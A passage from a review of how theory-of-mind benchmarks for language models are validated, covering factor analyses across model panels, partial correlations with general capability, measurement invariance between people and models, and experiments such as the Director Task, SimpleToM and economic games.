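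Federiakin also objects, more fundamentally, that no set of questions can be proved to represent a skill such as mathematical reasoning, because the skill can be applied in endlessly many situations. Benchmark makers tend to collect an enormous number of questions in the hope of representing every aspect of a skill, which makes the random error tiny but doesn't solve this problem. Theory-of-mind benchmarks have the same problem. A benchmark with 10,000 false-belief stories would measure a model's success on such stories very precisely, but it might never test whether the model recognizes a tactless remark.

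### CogBattery

Hou and colleagues used a broader range of tasks. They rewrote 13 tasks from experimental psychology as text and gave them to 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models came from 23 families (series from one developer, such as Llama or Qwen) and had between 0.36 billion and 141 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The tasks fell into five groups according to their origin: working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning and metacognition, the ability to judge one's own knowledge.

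Only the two tasks in the social reasoning group concern theory of mind. One consists of stories about true and false beliefs. The other, recursive mindreading, has questions with up to seven layers of mental states.

According to parallel analysis, the 13 scores had two dimensions. The first accounted for 39% of the variance, as it would if every pair of tasks correlated at about .34. It correlated at .80 with the logarithm of a model's parameter count, so it largely separates big models from small ones. When Hou and colleagues removed the effect of size from every task, the first dimension's share of the variance fell to 27%. The second dimension was only a little larger than chance would produce, and it changed a good deal when they resampled the model families. They found no convincing interpretation of it.

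The general dimension is much weaker here than in ordinary benchmarks. Twelve of the 13 tasks had reliabilities of at least .87, so noise does not explain the difference. Part of the explanation may be that small models follow response patterns unrelated to the ability being tested. In one metacognition task, a model had to bet one or two sweets on each answer, and 37 of the 54 models always made the same bet.

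Hou and colleagues then tested whether the five human task groups help predict models' scores. They set aside one model family and used the others to estimate how a model's score on a given task depends on its general level on the remaining 12. Next, they added the model's scores on other tasks from the same group and checked whether predictions for the set-aside family improved. For the false-belief score, they added the recursive mindreading score. They repeated this for every family and every task.

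The average error fell by 3%, with a 95% interval from a 6% increase to a 6% reduction. About 15% of the 600,600 possible ways to divide the tasks into groups of the same sizes did at least as well as the human groups. On average, two tasks from the same group correlated no more strongly than two from different groups.

A result like this could mean that the method can't detect groups. To check, Hou and colleagues simulated 100 panels in which tasks from the same group correlated more strongly than tasks from different groups, to about the extent seen in one human sample. In 97 panels, no more than 5% of random groupings matched the real one, so the comparison with random groupings is quite sensitive. The reduction in error is much less sensitive, since its interval excluded zero in only 26 panels. Together, these results are moderately good evidence that the human groups are weaker in these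 models than in that sample. Hou and colleagues rightly add that failing to find an advantage doesn't prove the groups are no better than random ones.

The direct comparison with people is less clear. In 345 people who had done five of the tasks, pairs of tasks from the same group correlated more strongly than other pairs, by .16 on average. In models the difference was −.02. But the interval for the gap between these two differences runs from −.10 to .37, which includes zero.

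These results provide little evidence about theory of mind in particular. The 13 tasks form 78 pairs, of which 11 are within a group, and only one of those 11 is the pair of theory-of-mind tasks. If the correlation between these two tasks were .30 higher, the average within-group correlation would rise by less than .03. Two sub-tests are also too few to test a one-factor model, however many AI models take them.

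Both scores also have weaknesses. The false-belief score came from 14 questions. Depending on how Hou and colleagues presented the stories, between 16 and 34 of the 54 models got all 14 right, so the test can't separate the better models. The same models answered only 30% of further check questions correctly, compared with 67% for people. In recursive mindreading, only 28 models clearly beat chance on the simplest control questions, which don't ask about mental states. For the other 26, a low score could easily reflect trouble with the story or the answer format.

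### What remains after removing general capability

Suppose a better panel showed that two theory-of-mind tests correlate at .70 across models. In people that would be a remarkable result. In models it might only mean that capable models do well on both, as they do on mathematics and programming. A partial correlation separates the two possibilities. It estimates how closely two tests would correlate among models with the same level of general capability. If r₁₂ is the correlation between the tests, and r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with general capability, then

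partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If each test correlates at .80 with general capability, we should expect the tests to correlate with each other at .80 × .80 = .64 for that reason alone. The observed correlation of .70 is only .06 higher. Dividing that difference by .36, the share of each test's variance that capability doesn't explain, gives a partial correlation of .17. Squaring this shows that the tests share less than 3% of the remaining variance.

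The result changes quickly with the correlation between each test and general capability. In the table, the two tests always correlate at .70.

| Each test's correlation with general capability | Partial correlation between the tests |
|---|---|
| .50 | .60 |
| .70 | .41 |
| .80 | .17 |
| .84 | −.02 |

A correlation of .70 between sub-tests therefore doesn't show whether they share anything beyond general capability. If four sub-tests all correlate at .70, the first component captures 78% of the variance and alpha is .90, which looks like excellent support for a total score. But if each sub-test also correlates at .80 with general capability, controlling for general capability reduces the first component to 38% (four unrelated tests would give 25%) and alpha to .44.

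Measurement noise can make the partial correlation too high or too low. If the measure of general capability is slightly unreliable, adjusting for it removes too little of capability's influence. In the example, if that measure had a reliability of .90, the true partial correlation would be about −.04 rather than .17. Noise in the theory-of-mind tests has the opposite effect. If the capability measure were perfect but each test had a reliability of .80, correcting for the tests' unreliability would raise the partial correlation from .17 to about .38. Researchers need good estimates of all three reliabilities before they accept a small partial correlation as accurate.

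There is also a reasonable objection to removing general capability at all. A model may become good at understanding minds *because* it becomes more capable, in which case the adjustment removes real theory of mind too. Models may therefore be able to reason about beliefs even if the partial correlation is low. A low partial correlation would show that the theory-of-mind total ranks models in nearly the same order as a general benchmark does, and that whatever the sub-tests add is mostly specific to each of them. A buyer who already knew the models' general scores would learn little from the total, but the individual sub-scores could still be useful.

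### A false-belief test in 41 models

Parameter count is a convenient proxy for general capability, but it predicts theory-of-mind scores only loosely. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models from five families on stories like the Sally-Anne task, in which a character either watches someone move an object or is away at the time. The test had 192 passages, with 16 versions of each of 12 scenarios.

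Each passage ended with an unfinished sentence, such as "John thinks the book is in the". Trott and colleagues measured the probability the model gave each of the two places as the next word, rather than asking it for an answer. They counted a model as correct if it gave the higher probability to the original place when John had been away and to the new place when he had watched the move.

Fourteen of the 41 models (34%) reliably changed their probabilities according to what John knew. Average accuracy was 56%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the best models reached 74.5%. The 613 human participants, who each completed one passage, averaged about 83%. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about 8 percentage points. Neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning (extra training to follow requests) made a clear difference. Together, the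 three properties explained 44% of the variation in accuracy.

The study also found that what John knew and the choice of verb separately affected answers on this one test. Both people and models were more likely to choose the original place after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", whether or not John had seen the move. Trott and colleagues suggest that people tend to say "thinks" when a belief is doubtful, and that a model can learn this from word patterns alone. The verb's effect in people was close to the middle of the range for models, but the effect of what John knew was larger in people than in any of the 41 models.

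A model that tends to choose the original place whenever the text contains "thinks" will gain points on false-belief stories and lose them on true-belief stories. If a benchmark contains only false-belief stories, this tendency looks like theory of mind. Scores on two such sub-tests could then correlate across models because both use the verb "thinks".

Trott and colleagues used only one kind of task, so they couldn't test whether scores on different theory-of-mind tests correlate. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026), which used passages from the same collection, acknowledges that other variants of the false-belief task might give a different pattern of results.

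Scores on different theory-of-mind tasks may not improve together as models are updated. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) compared successive versions of Llama, Phi and Mistral. Scores on true-belief stories, which mainly test comprehension, rose on average in all three series. False-belief scores showed signs of improvement only in Mistral, while Llama and Phi improved on some other questions about characters' states of mind. If one ability were behind all these tasks, newer versions should have improved on them together. However, three series are too few to estimate a factor, and false-belief scores stayed below .6 on a scale from 0 to 1, so there was little progress to compare. Performance can also be uneven within a single model. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) found that GLM4 did well on false beliefs about contents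 but struggled with false beliefs about location.

### Problems with model panels

**Related models.** Statistical tests usually treat each member of a sample as a separate piece of evidence. Two sizes of Llama share most of their training data and methods, so the second adds less evidence than a new model from another developer would. All 41 models in Trott and colleagues' study came from five families, and many were pairs of the same model before and after instruction tuning. Hou and colleagues handled this better by resampling and setting aside whole families. Even different developers train on overlapping internet text, as Krakauer points out, and aim to do well on the same published benchmarks. Scores can therefore rise together without any shared way of solving the tasks.

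**These studies test too few models.** With 19 unrelated models, an observed correlation of .70 has a 95% interval from about .36 to .88. With 156, the interval is .61 to .77. Partial correlations are usually smaller than ordinary correlations, so they require even more models. A researcher would need about 280 unrelated models to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a partial correlation of .17 from zero, far more than the number of model families in any of these studies.

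Results from the smallest panels of models can be misleading. Haznitrama and colleagues built a battery from three neuropsychological tests: Raven's matrices, a search task that requires keeping track of opened boxes, and a card-sorting task with changing rules. Across ten models, the battery's average correlated at .86 (interval about .50 to .97) with the average of standard benchmarks. They present this correlation as validation of the battery, but the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated at only .09 with the same benchmarks. The average tracked general capability well even though one of its parts apparently did not, and the same could just as easily happen with a theory-of-mind total.

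Scores may be affected by contamination, meaning that a model saw the test questions, or close copies of them, during training. Hu and colleagues describe a related problem, "training away", in which people submit new test items to a commercial model and its developer uses them to update the model. The model then appears more sophisticated although it computes its answers as before. If a developer's training data include all the well-known theory-of-mind tests, its models will do better on all of them, which strengthens the correlations between tests. If only the Sally-Anne task has leaked, its correlations with the other tests will probably weaken. Hou and colleagues reused published materials and did not check for contamination. Trott and colleagues used stories written for the original experiment, which lowers the risk, but these have since become public.

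Krakauer notes that a benchmark becomes useless for factor analysis once all the leading models score near the top. Researchers then replace it with a harder one, so a change in the factor over time may come from the models or from the new test. Studies of older and smaller models avoid this problem, but Hou and colleagues and Trott and colleagues tested only open-weight models, which leaves out the closed models that most people use and that now lead most rankings. A general factor that mostly separates tiny models from large ones might be much weaker among the leading models, or might mean something different.

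### Measurement invariance between people and AI models

Even a strong factor in a good panel might not be the one psychologists look for in people. Trott calls this possibility "differential construct validity", meaning that the same task could measure one thing in humans and another in language models. In a talk listed by RuCCS (2026), the cognitive science centre at Rutgers University, Trott proposed to examine the problem through correlations between tests, comparisons of development, and studies of the mechanisms inside models.

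Psychologists say that a test has measurement invariance across two groups if it relates to the factor in the same way in both. They check this in three stages. First, the same sub-tests must belong to the same factors in each group. Second, each sub-test must have the same loading in both. Third, members of the two groups who are at the same level on the factor must have the same expected score on every sub-test. It is safe to compare the groups' averages only if the test passes all three stages. Researchers usually skip these checks when they say that a model matches six-year-olds because both solve 75% of the tasks.

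Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, tried to begin at the first stage, using personality tests. They gave two questionnaires to 365 people in the UK and collected about 400 sets of answers from each of three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo). One measures six broad traits, such as extraversion and honesty-humility, and the other measures four dark traits, including sadism.

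On the six-trait questionnaire, the human answers fitted the expected factors only moderately well, but an exploratory analysis recovered most of them. The models' answers did not show the expected factors. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made factor analysis impossible. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the expected factor structure produced correlations above 1 between factors, and for GPT-4 the calculation did not converge. The exploratory analysis found factors for these two models, but they made little sense. In both, the first factor consisted almost entirely of items with reversed wording, where agreement counts against the trait. The models seem to have responded to the direction of the wording rather than to the content of the items. On the dark-trait questionnaire, none of the three models gave answers suitable for factor analysis. Peereboom and colleagues therefore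 couldn't run the formal test of invariance, which requires a common factor structure.

High honesty-humility scores should go with low scores on the dark traits, and in people the correlations were between −.33 and −.57. For GPT-4 they were weaker but still negative, at −.22 to −.24. A researcher who looked only at total scores could easily have reported these correlations as evidence that the questionnaires work for GPT-4.

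This does not show that AI models have no theory-of-mind factor. The study used personality questionnaires, which have no right answers, and its three models are now old. More importantly, Peereboom and colleagues treated one model as a population and each set of its answers as a person. All the sets came from the same parameters and differed only in random sampling and in the setting that controls how random it is. A panel of different models varies in ability, and a factor could reflect that variation. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that a model might be more like an individual than a population, in which case their method could not recover its traits. The study gives good reason not to assume that models share the human factor structure, but it cannot show what structure a panel would have.

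Ability tests provide some more direct evidence. In CogBattery, models reproduced nine-digit lists more often than people did (75% against 33%), presumably because the digits stayed in view. But they repeated three digits backwards correctly only 61% of the time, compared with 96% for people. If the two versions were as hard for models as they are for people, no level of ability could produce both results. Haznitrama and colleagues found something similar when they compared which conditions of their tests were difficult. People agreed closely with one another, with a typical correlation of .79. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched the human pattern about as well (.72 and .79), while the correlation for the other eight models was near zero or negative. Most tests had only 11 human participants, but the gap between the two leading models and the rest raises the possibility that invariance fails for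 weak models and holds better for strong ones.

A proper study of theory of mind would give the same items to several hundred people and a large panel of models, then compare the sub-tests' factor loadings and difficulties between the two groups. The false-belief results suggest including a comparison of true-belief and false-belief stories. If true-belief stories are nearly as hard as false-belief stories for a model, but both are trivial for adults, the model's errors probably don't come from the step that makes false-belief tasks difficult for a three-year-old.

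### The case for tests made for AI

If human tests mean something different in models, researchers could stop borrowing them. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are "broken" for language models because their makers adopted an assumption about people along with the methods used to test them. We expect a person who correctly predicts what someone will do to reason consistently about other questions on the same situation, so a test needs only a few of those questions. Language models are known to be less consistent. Riemer and colleagues say that most benchmarks measure only "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict other people's behaviour, and do not directly test whether a model adapts to a new partner.

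*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) makes the related argument that a person's success on a false-belief task counts as evidence of theory of mind partly because of other findings: the ability appears early in childhood, applies specifically to agents, and can vary independently of general intelligence. A model might have learned the answer from similar stories, so claims about models may need the same kind of supporting evidence. Of the three findings, a partial correlation could supply only the last. That finding is less well supported in people than the argument suggests, since among the adults in Navarro's study the theory-of-mind tests correlated more with fluid intelligence than with each other.

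Riemer and colleagues argue persuasively that existing benchmarks leave out adaptation to a partner. A model that predicts a partner's next move and then ignores the prediction would score well on most of them but be a poor partner. However, a test of adaptation would probably correlate with general capability too, and its makers would still have to show that it shares something beyond general capability with the other sub-tests before adding it to a total. Abandoning human tests altogether would also remove the human data needed to check invariance. It would be more informative to give both kinds of test to the same large panel of models, along with mathematics and programming benchmarks, and see which tests still correlate after controlling for general capability.

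## Experiments that give the same AI model different theory-of-mind tasks

Correlations across a panel of models can't show whether a particular model that handles beliefs in one task also handles them in another. Researchers therefore also give the same model both tasks, or the same task with a changed question, picture or story. They have found large gaps in performance, but many shrink when the researchers rephrase the question, so it is often unclear whether a gap reflects a difference in ability or only in how the question was asked.

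### Nine models on the Director Task and the animated triangles

In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. In their version of the Director Task, a model sees three coloured blocks of different sizes on a table, with the director on the far side. A partition hides one block from the director. If the partition hides the large block and the director asks for the largest block, the model should choose the medium one.

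Each model answered three separate prompts about each of 12 scenes. One asked which blocks the director could see. Another gave the director's instruction and asked which block to move. The third asked about the director's view and then which block to move. On average, the models were right about the director's view 71% of the time, but chose the right block only 12% of the time when they got the instruction alone. In 78% of those cases, they picked the block that the director couldn't see.

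The 12% average describes none of the models well. One model got every scene right, and the other eight got one right between them.

| Model | Director's view (of 12) | Block to move (of 12) | Block to move, after the view question (of 12) | Intention score on the triangles (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 12 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 12 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 3.0 |
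| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 1.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 8 | 2.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |

Zhang and colleagues gave seven of the models control scenes in which the director could see every block. All seven chose the right block at least 11 times out of 12, so poor vision is not the main cause of the errors. The prompt matters much more. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 0 to 12 correct when it first had to answer the question about the director's view, so it could use that view but didn't unprompted. GPT-5.4 stayed at 0, but in the two-part prompt it was right about the director's view only 3 times, compared with 10 when that question came alone. The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Typical adults find the task hard too. In published studies, their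 accuracy drops by about 44 percentage points between the two kinds of question.

In the triangles task, each model saw one image containing 16 numbered frames from a clip and described what happened. Three other AI models scored the descriptions. On the four clips in which one triangle influences the other's mind, the nine models averaged 2.3 out of 5 for attributing intention, compared with 4.3 for typical adults and 2.9 for autistic adults in an earlier study.

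These low scores may reflect trouble reading a grid of still frames more than trouble attributing intentions. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the order of the frames for four of the models, the scores hardly changed, which suggests that the models made little use of the movement. The comparison with people is also loose, because human raters scored the human descriptions, while AI judges scored the models' descriptions. The AI judges had scored 14 published examples accurately, but nobody checked their scores for the models' descriptions.

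No model was closest to typical adults on both tasks. Zhang and colleagues take this mismatch as evidence that a model's theory of mind fragments from task to task, but much of it comes from how they measured closeness. On the Director Task they used the gap between the first two columns of the table, as a proportion, which was about .44 for typical adults and .34 for autistic adults. Kimi K2.6 had a gap of .42 and so counts as close to typical adults, although it got most of the first question and all of the second wrong. Gemini 3.0 Pro made no mistakes, and its gap of zero is nearer to autistic adults' .34 than to typical adults' .44. Zhang and colleagues recognise that this last result is an artefact. On the triangles, autistic adults had the lower average on both scoring scales, so any model that scores very low, for whatever reason, will be closer to them.

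The correlation between the models' rankings on the two tasks has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues used the gap as the Director Task score and found a correlation of −.19. But for the models that never chose the right block, a larger gap only means that they understood the director's view better. If we instead rank the models by their answers about the director's view, the correlation with the triangles becomes about +.31. With nine models, the 95% interval around either figure is more than 1.2 wide, so the study can't show whether the two tasks depend on a shared ability.

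### What a dissociation shows

Psychologists call it a dissociation when someone does well on one task and badly on another. A single underlying ability can produce this pattern if one task requires more of it, just as a person may be able to jump over a bar at one metre but not at two.

A double dissociation, in which one model passes only task A and another passes only task B, is stronger evidence because a difference in difficulty can't explain both results. But the two models may also differ in how they handle demands specific to each task.

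In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) found a double dissociation of this kind and then traced its causes. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, all long out of date, five tests: false belief, irony, the Hinting Task, the Strange Stories and faux pas. GPT-4 scored below people on faux pas but matched or outscored them on the other four tests. LLaMA2 scored below people on irony, hints and the Strange Stories but above them on faux pas, with a perfect score in 14 of 15 runs.

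In one faux pas story, Jill has just bought new curtains, and Lisa tells her they are horrible. The scored question was whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. GPT-4 usually replied that the story didn't make this clear, which earned no points. Strachan and colleagues then asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 got every story right.

LLaMA2's success was also misleading. In the original test, the right answer is always that the speaker didn't know. Strachan and colleagues wrote new stories in three versions, one with a faux pas, one neutral and one implying that the speaker did know. GPT-4's answers changed with the version. LLaMA2 answered the neutral stories and those implying knowledge in much the same way, and it reported an offensive remark in every version. It probably scored so well on the original test because it tended to assume that the speaker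 didn't know.

Neither model's faux pas score therefore reflected how well it understood the stories. Publishing a profile instead of a total score wouldn't have prevented the mistake, since the profile would have listed faux pas as GPT-4's weakness and LLaMA2's strength.

For the human comparison, Strachan and colleagues recruited about 250 people, roughly 50 for each of the five tests, and each person took only one test. The study therefore can't show how the tests correlate in people, or whether individual people's scores vary as much across the tests as GPT-4's do.

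To show that two abilities are distinct, researchers would need several tests of each, in different formats. If a model failed most tests of one ability and passed most tests of the other, whatever the format, then format would no longer explain the difference well. That result would still describe only one model, and whether the abilities form separate factors depends on how scores correlate across a panel of models.

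### Recognising a mental state and using it

The largest body of evidence for a gap within models compares explicit and applied theory of mind. An explicit question asks what a character believes or knows, and an applied question requires the model to use that mental state to predict or judge what the character does. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) compares the two with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and whether paying was reasonable.

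Leading models answered over 95% of the awareness questions correctly. Many of them, including GPT-5 (added in a later version of the study), scored at least 30 percentage points lower on the behaviour questions. This gap made some averages nearly meaningless, as two small models illustrate.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 93.5% | 35.3% | 15.5% | 48.1% |
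| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.1% | 32.9% | 49.8% | 48.2% |

Every question has two possible answers, so guessing would give about 50%. Guessing could explain Llama-3.2-3B's judgement score, but Qwen-2.5-14B's 15.5% is too low for that. Qwen-2.5-14B must usually have judged the characters as if they knew about the mould.

Still, the gap between awareness and behaviour doesn't show that they are separate factors, because two scores can differ widely and also correlate strongly. Among the seven models with the lowest averages, awareness scores were 46 points higher than behaviour scores, yet the two correlated at .78. However, that correlation falls to .39 without GPT-3.5, the weakest model on both.

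The awareness questions may also be too easy. The main character in every story is unaware of the problem, so the right answer is always "no". A model that tends to answer "no" would do well without working out what Mary can see, much as LLaMA2 did well on faux pas. Adding stories in which the character does know about the problem would reveal this tendency.

In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested three small open-weight models to examine whether models lack the ability to apply what they recognise or have the ability but fail to use it. Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on awareness, 28.9% on behaviour and 26.2% on judgement, differences that are not visible in its total score of 51.5%.

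Adding a reminder of the character's mental state raised Llama's behaviour score to 63.2%. When Saxena and colleagues combined the reminder with a small amount of extra training on a related question, resetting the training each time, the score rose to 69.7%. Much of the failure therefore came from not using available information. But even 69.7% is unimpressive on a question with two options, particularly when the model has just been reminded of the fact it needs.

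Help that improved a model's answers to one applied question could also worsen its answers to another. When Saxena and colleagues showed Llama a solved example from the same kind of scenario, its behaviour score rose to 66.0% while its judgement score fell to 14.0%. Its total score rose to 59.8%, so a developer who looked only at the total would have missed the fall in judgement.

The gap is also much less consistent outside SimpleToM. On OpenToM, a benchmark of longer stories, the three models' explicit scores ranged from 0.8 points below their applied scores to 8.5 points above. On DynToM, which tests mental states as they change over time, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 7.3 points higher on applied questions than on explicit ones. These benchmarks don't pair their questions as closely as SimpleToM does, so the comparison is rough. Saxena and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting explicit and applied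 accuracy separately, but the results give little reason to expect the same gap on every benchmark.

### The same problem in a different setting

Another way to test a model's consistency is to keep the reasoning the same and change only the story. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, did this with two imaginary worlds. In the first, Jason stands next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each holds apples, oranges or both. He has beliefs about what is in each container and may like one fruit or both. In the second, a character at a foreign film festival chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. Each film is action, romance or both. Every situation in one world has a counterpart in the other, with genres in place of fruit and waiting in place of walking.

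Muchovej and colleagues gave GPT-4o every combination of beliefs, desires and actual contents (243 in each world) and recorded how likely it rated each action. In both worlds, its predictions were closest to those of a simple program that weighs a character's beliefs, desires and costs as people are thought to do. A researcher who tested GPT-4o in either world alone might have concluded that it reasons about minds much as people do.

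However, GPT-4o's answers in one world were a poor guide to its answers in the other. Its predicted actions correlated at only .48 across matching situations. Muchovej and colleagues also gave the model the action and asked what the character believed or wanted. Inferred beliefs correlated at .78 between the two worlds, but inferred desires at only .18. When the model had to infer both at once, the correlation was .39.

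They also tested whether predictions and inferences agreed within one world. If a model infers from Jason's walk to the basket that he dislikes apples, it should also predict that a Jason who dislikes apples will walk to the basket. GPT-4o often failed this check, even though it could have passed by inferring beliefs and desires that no human would infer, as long as it then predicted the original action from them.

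This is good evidence that GPT-4o doesn't use one stable method for all its answers, and the consistency check is the strongest part of it. The comparison between worlds is less clear, because the extra walk and the extra wait may not be equivalent. Someone who likes both fruits might walk 50 steps for a better choice but wouldn't necessarily wait an extra 85 minutes for a better film. Muchovej and colleagues expected correlations close to 1, but they didn't measure how consistent people are across the two worlds. They also expect other language models to behave similarly, but they tested only GPT-4o, in November 2024, and one model isn't enough to infer that.

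These correlations are calculated across questions within one model, so they are not comparable with correlations between sub-tests across a panel. But they do matter for choosing benchmark questions. If a model's inferences about desires depend this much on whether the story is about fruit or films, a sub-test set in one type of scene mostly measures performance in that type of scene.

### Two economic games

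Games avoid some of the problems of story questions because a player's choices have measurable payoffs. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used two games against computer opponents. In the inspection game, the player is an employee who decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while the computer employer decides whether to inspect. The employer tracks the employee's choices and takes into account how its own choices affect the employee's expectations. The other game is rock-paper-scissors against opponents that reason at three levels of sophistication.

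GPT-5 earned about as much as people in the inspection game and much more than people in rock-paper-scissors, where its scores improved against more sophisticated opponents. DeepSeek's chat model earned less than people in both games. Only these two models played both, and GPT-5 beat DeepSeek's model's scores in each, so the results could reflect one theory-of-mind ability, general capability, or two separate abilities that GPT-5 happens to have.

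The effect of prompting differed more between the games. Sohail and colleagues asked some models to predict the opponent's next move before choosing their own. In the inspection game, this raised DeepSeek's average payoff from 18.0 to 25.1, close to the human level. In rock-paper-scissors, it did not significantly change DeepSeek's overall payoff, although its scores fell less steeply as opponents became more sophisticated.

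Even the gain in the inspection game may not reflect better reasoning about the opponent. With the new prompt, DeepSeek's predictions were no more accurate than chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted the opponent's moves significantly worse than chance, yet its payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4. Without the prompt, DeepSeek had shirked in almost every round. Across models and people, groups that switched more often between working and shirking earned more, so the prompt may have helped mainly by making the models less repetitive.

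Different people played each game, 67 in the first and 172 in the analysis of the second, so this study can't show whether people who are good at one game are also good at the other. Unlike the people, the models saw a record of the last ten rounds, which may partly explain GPT-5's lead in rock-paper-scissors.

### Models that reason before answering

Many newer models, called reasoning models, write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps with some of the weaknesses found in earlier experiments. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, January 2026) reported that GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini scored at or near the maximum on Sally-Anne tasks and the Strange Stories. Claude did almost as well on these with its reasoning switched off.

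Reasoning made more difference on altered false-belief tasks. On 14 newly written items, Claude earned 71% of the available points with reasoning and 50% without. But nearly every model failed on two of the seven types of alteration. In one, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. The flower is in plain view, so Adu should see it on returning. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest.

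The error may come from misunderstanding the physical scene rather than the character's mind, as with the transparent bag of popcorn. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which many errors on altered tasks disappeared once the researchers spelled out the physical facts. Strachan and colleagues gave altered false-belief tasks to 757 people, who also failed on half of the alterations. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps models find the right answer more reliably, rather than giving them a new way of reasoning about minds. With 14 items, the evidence for either view is limited.

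Reasoning doesn't raise all theory-of-mind scores together. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on three benchmarks. HiToM has questions about beliefs up to the fourth order, ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states. Two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, can run in either mode with the same parameters, which allows a well-controlled comparison.

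| Model and mode | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, direct answers | 55.8% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 48.1% | 64.8% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, direct answers | 58.6% | 73.2% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 68.0% | 71.4% | 77.5% |

With reasoning, both models improved on ToMBench but got worse on ToMATO. If reasoning only strengthened one ability behind all three benchmarks, the scores should have risen together, so it must also affect something specific to at least one of the benchmarks. Answer format may be one such factor, because DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode improved markedly when Gong and colleagues removed the multiple-choice options from HiToM.

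Gong and colleagues also found that errors on HiToM were concentrated in long answers, and they conclude that too much reasoning harms performance. Some of these errors may instead have occurred because answers were cut off. Where possible, the researchers limited answers to 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or roughly 8,000 characters of English, and DeepSeek R1's errors peaked at 8,000 to 10,000 characters. But the limit doesn't obviously explain why OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% to 69.3% on HiToM when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest.

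Newer models have not steadily closed the gap between recognising a mental state and using it. On SimpleToM's behaviour questions, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model from 2024, scored 84.1%, well above the newer GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues tested even more recent models, but whether most of them acted on the director's view depended on which of two prompts they got. A benchmark that used only one prompt would therefore rank them very differently depending on which one it used.

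## Whether theory-of-mind scores predict behaviour outside the test

A formative index could be worth reporting even without a dominant factor behind it, if it predicted how a child, a patient or an AI model behaves outside the test.

### What the evidence would have to show

Researchers should name the outcome they want to predict before they see the data. If they try twenty outcomes unrelated to the test, about one will look statistically significant by luck. The total score should also predict the outcome better than its best sub-test does, because otherwise the sub-test would be enough. And it should improve on predictions made from a measure of general ability alone or, for AI models, general capability alone.

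A total score can predict behaviour better when its sub-tests correlate weakly with one another. Suppose four sub-tests each correlate at .20 with children's popularity. If they correlate with one another at .10, their total correlates with popularity at .35. If they correlate with one another at .70, the total's correlation with popularity is only .23, because the sub-tests provide mostly the same information. But this benefit depends on every sub-test being relevant. If only one of the four predicts popularity and the sub-tests correlate with one another at .10, the total correlates with popularity at .09, less than half the useful sub-test's own correlation of .20.

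A total theory-of-mind score can seem to predict an outcome even when it adds almost nothing to what general capability already predicts. For example, if the total correlates at .50 with the outcome, general capability correlates at .60 with the outcome, and the total correlates at .80 with general capability, then the partial correlation between the total and the outcome, controlling for general capability, is only .04.

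### Children's social lives

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, found the same small correlation between theory-of-mind scores and two different outcomes. *Meta-Analysis of Theory of Mind and Peer Popularity* (2015) covered 20 studies with a total of 2,096 children aged two to ten, and found a correlation of .19 between theory-of-mind scores and popularity. The correlation was stronger for girls (.30) than for boys (.12). A correlation of .19 means that about 56 of every 100 children in the top half on theory of mind would also be in the top half for popularity.

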